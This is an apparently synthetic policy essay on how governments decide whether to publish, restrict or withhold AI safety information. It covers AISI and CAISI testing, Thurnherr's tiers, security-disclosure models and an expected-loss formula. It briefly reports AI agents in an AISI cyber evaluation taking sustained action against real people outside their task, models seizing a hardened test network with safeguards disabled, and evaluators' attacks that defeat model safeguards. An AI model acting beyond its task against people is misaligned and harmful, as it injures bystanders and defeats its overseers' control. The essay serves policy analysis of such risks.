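# Criteria and Review Schedules for Government Policies on Sharing AI Safety Information

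## What AI safety information governments hold and with whom they share it

A few governments now test advanced AI models, often before public release. They check whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, or could act in ways its operators do not control. Governments also collect reports from the companies that develop the models. *AI safety information* means what a government knows about the dangers of AI systems and the defences against them: test results, test methods, weaknesses, incident reports and forecasts. A government's *disclosure policy* is the set of rules it uses to decide who may see which of this information, and when.

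A government can publish AI safety information, keep it secret, or use *restricted sharing*, which means giving it to a chosen group, such as developers, infrastructure operators or allied governments, but not to the public. The right choice for a piece of information can change from one year to the next, because it depends on what adversaries already know and can do, how fast defenders can respond, and how capable the models have become. An adversary here is any state, criminal group or individual who would use the information to cause harm.

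### The testing bodies and their sources

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its main work is *capability evaluation*, which means testing what a model can do, mostly in areas where it could cause serious harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published before the name change, lists its priorities as chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards (the measures a developer uses to make a model refuse harmful requests).

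AISI produces much of its information itself, but only on models that developers let it access. Before release, developers give this access voluntarily, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. To test a model well, AISI needs more than an ordinary customer gets, so it asks for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and talks with the company's engineers about their internal results. AISI therefore holds both its own findings and a good deal of information that companies gave it in confidence.

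The US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It too works by voluntary agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted at the time that every major US developer took part, although CAISI had no permanent legal standing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)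 puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

Unlike AISI and CAISI, which rely on developers' goodwill, the EU AI Office has a legal claim to information because it supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Office is part of the European Commission. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points to Annexes IV and XI of the Act, which require companies to provide the same sort of details that he would like them to share before they train a model. This legal basis matters for disclosure because a company that dislikes what AISI or CAISI publishes can stop lending them models, but it cannot opt out of the Act in the same way.

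### Kinds of information

Evaluation results are the most visible kind of safety information, and they come both before and after a model's release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. After release, on 1 December 2026, the institute published a further result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the cost of a median success as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists AISI's substantial caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending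 the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the network was smaller and tidier than a real firm's systems.

Test methods are a separate kind of information, since a government can publish a score without the test behind it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the US centre. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. But it wants to share enough with developers to make its results credible without revealing its full methodology, even to them; a developer who knew every task could train a model to pass.

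Governments also hold information about weaknesses in safeguards. An evaluator may find an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and AISI describes passing such findings to the developer so that the safeguard can be improved. Flaws in ordinary software are a newer worry, because models now find these themselves. In Zero Energy, for example, the range's router had an unintended misconfiguration that let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. This was harmless in a simulation, but discovering a similar flaw in a product that thousands of firms use would be valuable to an attacker until the maker fixed it. One of OpenAI's two tests for a "Critical" cyber model, set out in its *path to astra*, is whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

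Incident reports describe harm or near-harm that has already happened. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident from one of its own cyber evaluations. It had given internet access to AI agents (models that carry out sequences of actions on their own), and they took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then set out its fixes, including tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests, in the hope that others doing similar work could use them.

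Capability forecasts are estimates of what future models will be able to do. Some are only about a sentence long. For example, when AISI reported the Zero Energy result, it stated that it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) put this statement near the top. Other forecasts draw on developers' confidential data, which is the last kind of information covered here. Belfield's examples include a training run's expected start and end dates, the amount of computing it will use, a description of the training data, and the location of the computing cluster. These details could help a government decide when to have its testers ready, but a competitor could use them to infer a release date or cost structure. Belfield also observes that training locations will become more obvious as clusters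 grow, and that satellite data can reveal energy sources. Some of this information may therefore become less sensitive regardless of what governments and developers decide about sharing it.

### The audiences

The public is the widest audience, and governments often publish information to reach a narrower group within it. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a companion post in which its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Warnings like this matter to operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure, but they may also need details that a government would not want to publish, such as which product has an unfixed flaw.

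*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what AI developers should report only to government and what they should also share with other developers and with independent experts in universities and civil society. A government deciding what to pass on faces much the same choice. Under the proposal, only government would receive details of development, such as a model's architecture and the company's upcoming training runs. Government, other developers and these experts would all receive risk assessments, reports of incidents (including near misses), evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive information only if it contributed some, and the experts would have to be able to keep the material secure.

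Kolt and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to draw. A technique for making a model follow its developers' intentions reduces risk but also helps developers build a capable model, so it is unclear whether it should go to government alone.

Governments also share safety information with their allies. The UK and US institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, and in 2024 the United States convened the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members committed to share findings "as appropriate". By September 2026 the United States had become more restrictive. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold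 models from UK agency*). The stated aim was to secure US systems first (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The request applied to access to models, not to reports about them, but an institute that cannot test a model has no results of its own to share.

Officials with security clearance form the narrowest audience. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI also limits what its own staff can see by dividing them into groups with named lists and need-to-know access, and it uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test.

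### What release can achieve and what it can damage

The most direct benefit of sharing this information is that recipients can fix weaknesses. A developer that learns which attack defeats its safeguards can work on them, and a firm that learns how far a model gets inside a hardened network can rethink its own network. Sharing also helps research, because AISI believes the science of evaluation improves when more parties attempt it from different angles.

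Lara Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that if institutes in several countries agreed on standards for testing models and estimating risks, developers would not have to meet conflicting demands and would have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. She also notes that the UK and US institutes have limited capacity, so partners who see their methods and research plans early could take on some of the work.

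Publishing AI evaluations also supports public accountability, though this benefit is harder to measure. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News compares this to car safety testing, in which a US agency runs cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies and shares the data with the public. Published AI evaluations similarly let outsiders check a company's claims about its own product. They also help outsiders check the government. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. If nothing is published, outsiders have little means of telling whether that has happened.

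However, sharing this information can also enable misuse. Testers often need special methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use those methods too. Thurnherr argues that results alone can help a malicious actor or a competing state, because they may point to a line of research that had not looked promising. Rivals could also gain from work meant purely for safety, since research that makes a system safer tends to make it more reliable.

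The remaining large risk is that developers will stop cooperating. Companies that see their secrets handled carelessly may withhold whatever the law does not require them to share, and an institute may not know what to ask for. AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary access, so losing it could leave them almost unable to do their work.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies accepted in principle that these considerations need balancing. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". That phrase does not define how to weigh the benefit against the risk.

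### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, has proposed a way to sort information before anyone attempts that calculation. Her scope is narrow: what the UK and US institutes should share with the International Network, not what they should tell the public. She begins with information that would be useful to share because it could increase trust, build capacity or foster consensus, and puts two questions to it:

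1. Does it include potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks?

The answers can be no, unclear or yes, and they sort the information into three tiers.

| Tier and default | Answers | What Thurnherr places there |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share with the Network | No to both | Institutional lessons and strategy; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation infrastructure; definitions of an AI incident |
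| "Gray Area": decide case by case, by domestic priorities | Unclear on at least one, yes to neither | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; pre-release test results, once the model is out; post-release test results; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods |
| "High Trust": do not share with the Network for now, though perhaps with single allies | Yes to at least one | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; pre-release test results, while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; proprietary data such as model weights |

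The definition of an AI incident is an example of first-tier information. It specifies how much damage must occur and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. Institutes can discuss the definition without revealing secrets, and an international reporting system would need it. Detailed evaluation methods belong in the second tier because sharing them would let more institutes run serious tests, but a leak could help someone draw out the abilities the tests look for. A detailed report of a cyber incident at a leading AI company belongs in the third tier because it may reveal the company's vulnerabilities and so raise the risk that someone steals a model.

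Applying the two questions strictly would move some of the Gray Area to a higher tier. Thurnherr says that leaked evaluation methods could help malicious actors, which looks like a yes to the second question, yet she rates the risk as unclear. She acknowledges that her categories are broad and that results on one topic may be far more sensitive than results on another, and she wants later work to split the categories up. A coarse first sort is still useful, as long as nobody assumes that a tier's rating fits every document in it.

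In the table, the same pre-release test results are High Trust before the model comes out and Gray Area afterwards, because the situation around them has changed.

Thurnherr extends the point to the whole framework, which she says "will require frequent adaptation" because it rests on conditions that could change. The UK and US institutes might lose their information advantage, the Network's structure or membership might change, and good relations with AI companies might matter less if the institutes gained the power to compel disclosure. Some of these changes have begun. AISI's early access to American models, a large part of its advantage, became uncertain in September 2026. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments, reportedly on instructions from administration officials (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

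Thurnherr calls for continuous monitoring of such factors but does not say how to measure them or how often to review the tiers. Her list of changing conditions is also almost entirely about institutions and their relations with one another. It omits what adversaries have learned in the meantime, how quickly defenders can repair a weakness, and how much more a new model can do than the last one, though each could move a document from one tier to another.

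## How to weigh the benefit of release against its risk

Scholars of computer security and counterterrorism built models of disclosure long before any government tested an AI model. Those models center on whether adversaries already have a piece of information and whether defenders can use it. Their variables cover much of what Thurnherr's tiers leave out.

### Secrecy under repeated attack

Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system ends up safer when outsiders can study it and report its flaws. Military planners, however, hide their minefields. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argues that both groups can be right, because the value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can try and how much they learn from each attempt.

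His example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about it may well fall in, but his companions will see him fall and walk around it. If one of them posts its location online, later intruders can avoid it too. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because intruders can pass it many times without learning that it is there. The harm from release therefore depends on the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from each one, and how readily they tell one another. When all of these are high, release does the defender little harm, since attackers would soon have found out anyway. It does much more harm when attackers get only one try.

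Swire expected secrecy about the design of firewalls, packaged software and encryption to do little good, because all three face repeated attack. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* similarly argues that secrecy doesn't help much if an attacker can probe a system easily, and makes more sense if probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. Anyone with an account can try thousands of prompts against the safeguards of a public AI model, so a method of defeating them is more like a flaw in a firewall than a hidden pit. AISI's private test tasks are more like the pit, because outsiders have few chances to see them.

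Swire's finished article came out in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it has two variables. One is how far disclosure helps attackers, by tipping them off to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how far it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or by alerting more of them to the problem. Together they give four cases:

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
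|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open Source: publish | Information Sharing: try to reach defenders only |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public Domain: secrecy gains little | Military/Intelligence: keep secret |

Which case applies depends partly on how the defenders are organised. An army can check who its own people are and order them to adopt a fix, so it gains little from public disclosure. Disclosure does more good when many third parties use a system and nobody can notify only the friendly ones or make them adopt a fix. Similarly, if a weakness is in an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, a government can tell just that company. But the developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw it after release, and the government may not know who is running it.

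*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its factors as high or low rather than giving them numbers. Swire agreed in the comments that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

### When the adversary may already know

Prior knowledge matters more in counterterrorism, where officials often can't tell whether a terrorist group has noticed a weak point. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They separated three kinds: organisational information, about how terrorists operate; general information, which an analyst could use to discover unknown weaknesses; and target-specific information, about known weaknesses of a particular site. They thought the choice was fairly simple for organisational information,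 which a government should release whenever society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They used game theory to analyse the other two kinds.

In their game about general information, the government and the terrorists both search for weaknesses, the government to fix them and the terrorists to attack them. Releasing more information speeds up both searches. Searching uses up the terrorists' resources, and the government closes more weaknesses the longer they search, so at some point they stop and attack the best target they have found. The most important variable is which side searches better. If the government and the outside experts who use its data are much faster, release can make a long search pointless for the terrorists. They then attack sooner but hit a valuable target less often. If the terrorists are much faster, any release is bad.

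Shapiro and Siegel considered that second possibility highly unlikely, since many more people analyse weaknesses on society's side. One of their examples is a US border system that identified visitors by their fingerprints. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data on fingerprint readers from NIST's website to find that terrorists could evade detection by reducing the quality of their prints. They also proposed scanning more fingers from people with poor prints, and the programme began to adopt a version of this remedy. Before then, the same data could have helped a terrorist. The example supports openness, but Shapiro and Siegel's general judgement depends on how few analysts terrorist groups had in 2010. AI models that find flaws by themselves could weaken that judgement.

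Releasing information about a specific target has two opposing effects. It makes terrorists more likely to know about the site, but it usually makes an attack there less likely to succeed. The government should release the information if the second effect outweighs the first. That is most likely when terrorists probably know about the site already, when the information would improve defence a lot, and when officials expect little political backlash. Shapiro and Siegel derive a threshold for each site, and the government should release the information if its estimate of the chance that terrorists already know exceeds that threshold. The threshold falls as the defensive gain grows.

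The calculation is harder when there are several sites, because protecting one may divert the attack to another that the government values more. A larger defence budget strengthens the case for release, because information that makes spending more effective is worth more when the government has more to spend.

They also explain that restricted sharing works only when officials know which experts could help and what those experts need to see. This is easy for a known weakness at a known site, because the owner is the obvious person to tell. It often fails for general information. The managers of the fingerprint system, for example, had never considered that someone might game it in this way, so they had no reason to consult anyone. An owner who learns of a danger in private, without the pressure that publicity can bring, may also decide that fixing it costs too much. When the US nuclear regulator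 revised the list of threats that power plants must be able to defeat, it left out certain weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against.

Their survey of 186 US homeland security officials suggests that governments don't follow this reasoning. Of these officials, 97% said that resources for protection had grown since 2000, and 79% said that terrorists had learned more about potential targets. Both changes favour openness in the model, yet 67% reported that secrecy had increased, and 60% thought that the changes in information control had done nothing for safety or had reduced it. These are the opinions of one training centre's alumni, so they can't prove that the secrecy was excessive. One likely motive for secrecy is fear of political backlash after a release, to which 40% gave "a lot" of weight. Swire had similarly argued that government agencies have strong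 incentives to keep too much secret because they don't face a market test.

### Dangers without a patch

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show how easily an attacker could do it.

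Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that such arguments hold for software flaws for reasons that may not apply to AI research. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication ("counterfactual possession"), for example through independent rediscovery or from one another. They also consider whether attackers could use the knowledge, which depends on whether they would read and understand it, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge into an attack.

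Release helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a level of skill Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who gains also depends on what the publisher releases. A new insight helps strong groups that had just missed it, finished code helps weaker ones, and trained model weights help anyone who can't afford the computing to train a model. A government can use these differences to decide how much to publish, for instance by giving a test score but not the prompts behind it.

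On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have learned the information anyway, whether they can use it, and how many more people would work on a solution after publication. They then ask whether an effective solution exists and how hard it would be to spread it. Solutions are unusually easy to find and spread in software, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it to everyone.

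Publishing a flaw in a lock tends to help attackers more than defenders, because the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. The balance is even worse in nuclear engineering. If someone had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but no better able to protect their own.

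Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI were more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch quickly. Detection software offers limited protection, because attackers can train against it or use it to discard the fakes it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would.

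That conclusion is about research papers, and much of the argument for it is about attacks on social habits. AI safety information also includes software flaws that models find and attacks on a hosted model's safeguards. A company can often fix the flaws and block the attacks. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. A government should therefore make separate estimates for fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity.

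Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, everyone would publish, so they recommend asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. Allied governments with similar test results face the same problem. A government can assume that adversaries have information that is already public, but the possibility that an ally will publish is not a good reason to publish first if the two governments could agree to withhold the information.

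### A formula for the three choices

The three models identify what matters without giving a government a way to compare publication, restricted sharing and secrecy in numbers. The formula below does that. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of these scholars proposed it. It uses the following quantities:

- D is the harm if all adversaries hold the information and nobody fixes anything.
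- k, or *prior possession*, is the probability that adversaries already hold the information without its release.
- q is the chance that information leaks from a restricted group to adversaries.
- r, or the *fixable share*, is the fraction of the possible harm that defenders remove once they have the information. It is r_limited when only the restricted group has it and r_public when everyone does.
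- S is the value of the other public benefits of publication, such as research and accountability, in the same units as D.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Withhold | kD |
| Share restrictedly | [k + (1 − k)q](1 − r_limited)D |
| Publish | (1 − r_public)D − S |

If the government withholds the information, adversaries have it with probability k and defenders fix nothing, so the expected loss is kD. If the government shares it only with a restricted group, adversaries may still get it through a leak, which adds (1 − k)q to the probability k that they already had it, but by then the group has removed part of the harm. If the government publishes the information, every adversary is certain to have it, so k no longer matters. The expected loss is then the harm that the public can't fix, minus the other benefits of publishing.

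This example uses the illustrative values D = 100, q = 0.1, r_limited = 0.4, r_public = 0.5 and S = 0. If k = 0.2, the expected loss from withholding is 20. Under restricted sharing, the chance that adversaries have the information rises to 0.28, but only 60 of the 100 units of harm remain, so the expected loss is 16.8. The expected loss from publication is 50. Restricted sharing is therefore the best choice, though only slightly better than withholding. The table shows how the result changes with k.

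| k | Withhold | Share restrictedly | Publish, S = 0 | Publish, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 8.7 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 16.8 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 43.8 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 54.6 | 50 | 40 |

The thresholds are the values of k at which two options have the same loss. With these numbers, the loss from restricted sharing is 54k + 6, which equals the loss from withholding (100k) at k = 0.13 and the loss from publication (50) at k = 0.81. So withholding is best below 0.13, restricted sharing between 0.13 and 0.81, and publication above 0.81. If the other public benefits are worth 10, publication is best above k = 0.63. Because k usually rises over time, a government can also schedule its next review by how far k is from the next threshold.

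When S is zero, D has no effect on the choice, because doubling D doubles all three losses. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly write that a greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure, good or bad. When S is above zero, the choice depends on its size relative to D. If S stays at 10 but D is 1,000, the threshold for publication goes back up to 0.80, so a benefit that justifies publishing a moderate danger may not justify publishing a grave one.

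If S is zero, publication can beat restricted sharing only when the public can fix more of the harm than the restricted group can. With both fixable shares at 0.4, publication leads to a loss of 60, and restricted sharing leads to a smaller loss until k reaches 1. Suppose instead that the restricted group can fix only a tenth of the harm, because the people who need to act are scattered or the government doesn't know who they are. Restricted sharing is then best only when k is between 0.47 and 0.51. Swire's many third-party users and Shapiro and Siegel's missing experts are examples of this situation.

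The chance of a leak, q, mainly affects the choice between withholding and restricted sharing. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the lower threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.31. *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) gives some reason to expect such a rise, quoting Swire's observation that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years have become more prone to leak.

### When nothing can be fixed

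When no defence exists against the danger that information describes, r = 0 for every audience, and restricted sharing only adds the risk of a leak. At k = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the expected loss is 20 from withholding, 28 from restricted sharing and 100 − S from publication. Publication is therefore the best choice only if S exceeds 80, or (1 − k)D in general. This threshold is very high unless adversaries almost certainly have the information already. At k = 0.95, for example, it falls to 5.

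Weapons design is the classic case, and some research on pathogens comes close, because some viruses have no vaccine. But r is rarely zero for everything in a document. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that even in the nuclear case, basic knowledge of the size of the explosions and the threat of fallout would have helped people protect themselves. If a government finds that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, it could likewise publish a warning and keep the successful prompts secret. The warning and the prompts would each have their own k and r. This doesn't always work. Shapiro and Siegel point out that much scientific information, especially in biology, can't easily be divided into safe and dangerous parts.

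Officials should also define "fix" broadly. If a developer can delay a dangerous model or limit who may use it, r_limited is above zero even if nobody has a defence against the weapon itself. The developer can no longer do either once an open-weight model is in circulation.

### Problems with the formula

Nobody can measure k directly, and the other inputs are not much easier to measure, but a rough range may be enough. If a government believes that k is between 0.2 and 0.7, restricted sharing is the best option in the example at every value in that range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If the range is 0.05 to 0.3, the choice between withholding and restricted sharing remains open, but the government can see how bad a mistake would be. Restricted sharing is worse than withholding by 3.7 if k is 0.05, and withholding is worse by 7.8 if k is 0.3.

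A single k also treats all adversaries as one group. Suppose a hostile state accounts for 40 of the 100 units of possible harm and has the information with probability 0.9, while criminals account for the other 60 and have it with probability 0.1. An official who considers only the state will set k at 0.9 and publish, for an expected harm of 50 units. Weighting each group by the harm it could do gives a k of 0.42, and restricted sharing would reduce the expected harm to about 29 units. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. Even the weighted k assumes that everyone who obtains the information can use it, which is often untrue, as their Goldilocks zone shows.

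The formula also assumes that defenders learn nothing while the government withholds information. Large technology companies may find a weakness on their own, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought they were the most likely to do so in some cases. If defenders would have removed 30% of the harm without help, the harm from withholding at k = 0.2 falls from 20 to 14, which makes withholding better than restricted sharing.

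Publication may also change who attacks, so D isn't fixed. A report that a model can break into hardened networks might give new people the idea, or it might persuade others that defenders are now prepared, and an official can't tell from the formula which will happen. If publication raised D by a fifth, its loss would go from 50 to 60, and it would no longer be the better choice at any value of k below 1. If it lowered D by a fifth, it would be the better choice from k = 0.63, just as it is with S = 10.

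S may be the hardest input to estimate, because there is no agreed way to compare public accountability with the damage from a cyberattack. Shevlane and Dafoe leave non-security benefits out of their framework, though they say these could outweigh the harm. S can be negative if publication makes developers stop lending their models to the government. A government can still work out how large S would have to be for publication to be the best choice. In the example with k = 0.2, S would have to be above 33.2, about a third of the worst-case harm. People can then debate whether accountability is worth that much without agreeing on its exact value.

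These problems make it easy for an official to choose inputs that give the answer he wanted, and the survey suggests that this answer would often be secrecy. The formula can't prevent this, but it can show which facts would change a decision, even where it can't settle the decision. In the example with k = 0.2, restricted sharing is worse than withholding if the chance of a leak is above 0.17 instead of the assumed 0.1, or if the restricted group fixes less than 29% of the harm instead of the assumed 40%. Publication is justified on security grounds only if the public could fix more than 83%. An official with limited time should therefore first check how well the recipients keep secrets and how much they have fixed in the past.

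## What adversaries already know and can do

Prior possession, or k, covers only whether adversaries have the information now. An official also needs to know whether they could use it and how soon they would find it themselves, because that timing determines how fast k rises.

### States, criminals and individuals

What adversaries know and can do depends heavily on who they are. A state can pay people to look for software flaws for years, keep their findings secret and test them on copies of a target's equipment. It can also buy flaws that its own staff miss. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* mentions that the firm Exodus had supplied a law enforcement customer with an undisclosed flaw in the Firefox browser. Organised criminals employ fewer researchers but know how to run an attack, and they care about cost because they want a profit.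 An unskilled individual usually knows only what is public and may be unable to use it.

One release can therefore matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the others. The entries below are rough judgements about three examples.

| What the government releases | State | Organised criminals | Unskilled individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of an unfixed software flaw | May already hold them | Gain most, since they can use a flaw they might not have found | Gains little without a capable AI model |
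| Prompts that defeat a hosted model's safeguards | Gains little if it has its own models | Gain some convenience | Gains most |
| A score showing that a model can carry out a difficult attack | Learns which research is worth copying | Learn which model to try | Learns little he can act on |

A capable open-weight model changes several of these entries. It gives the individual some of the skill he lacked, and it makes jailbreak prompts for a hosted model less useful to everyone, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

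### How often two parties find the same flaw

The best measurements of rediscovery come from ordinary software and are almost ten years old. In 2017, two teams tried to measure how often someone else discovers a flaw that one party already knows about. Both wanted to inform a long-running debate over whether US agencies should tell software makers about the flaws they find or keep them for spying.

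*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private research group's collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, to see which of the flaws had become public. The flaws were "zero-days", meaning that the software's maker didn't know about them when the group found them. Outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws after a year, and an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the risk of such a discovery in the first ninety days was below 1%.

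According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or longer and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. Severe flaws and flaws in widely used programs didn't have shorter lives than others, so an official couldn't have used either trait to predict which flaws would stay secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reached a higher figure. They collected records of flaws reported to the makers of widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, and counted how often more than one party had reported the same flaw. The revised version of October 2017 gives an overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the original disclosure.

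In the first version of their paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported a rediscovery rate that rose over eight years to 19.6% in 2016. They combined such rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency was using, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government had kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate is much weaker than the rates because it depends on a guess about the agency's stock of flaws.

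The two teams disagree largely because they studied different kinds of flaws and counted rediscoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart looked at flaws that specialists had thought worth writing an exploit for, and counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws in products that many people search at once, often for a reward and with similar tools, so duplicates were more likely. Their window for rediscovery was also shorter in practice, because few people keep looking for a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

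Neither rate is quite what a government needs. As Lawfare points out, critics of secrecy worry mostly about adversaries who find a flaw and keep quiet about it, and a count of public disclosures can't show how often that happens. Ablon and Bogart acknowledged that their collection was small and possibly unusual. Some people in the trade thought their estimates of how long zero-days last were too high. Brown, of Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience a zero-day lasted about one year on average and three at most.

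The difference affects how soon restricted sharing becomes better than withholding. In the previous section's example, that happens once k passes 0.13. If k starts at 0.05 and adversaries find the information at a rate of 5.7% a year, k reaches 0.13 after about 18 months. At 12.7% a year, a generous reading of the figure from Herr and colleagues, it takes about eight months.

### Rediscovery by AI systems

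AI models may have made both rates out of date. Two attackers may now run the same model, which should make them more likely to find the same flaws in a program than two people with different training and habits. Nobody seems to have repeated either 2017 count for flaws found by AI, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a security company, Hacktron. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on 15 known flaws in Fider, an open-source web application for collecting users' feedback. AI tools from two other companies, XBOW and Aikido, had already found the flaws, and Fider's maintainers had fixed them. Hacktron ran each model separately, in the same software framework, on the code from before the fixes to see which flaws it would find. The models had no internet access, and the fixes appeared after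 the stated end of their training data, so the models should not have seen the answers.

Pedhapati and colleagues concluded that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones but that the gap was narrow and closing quickly. It is therefore plausible that an adversary with a free model could rediscover a flaw. However, Fider is a small application, the company was testing its own product, and it gave every model a program known to contain flaws. An adversary who must choose among thousands of programs will find any particular flaw less often.

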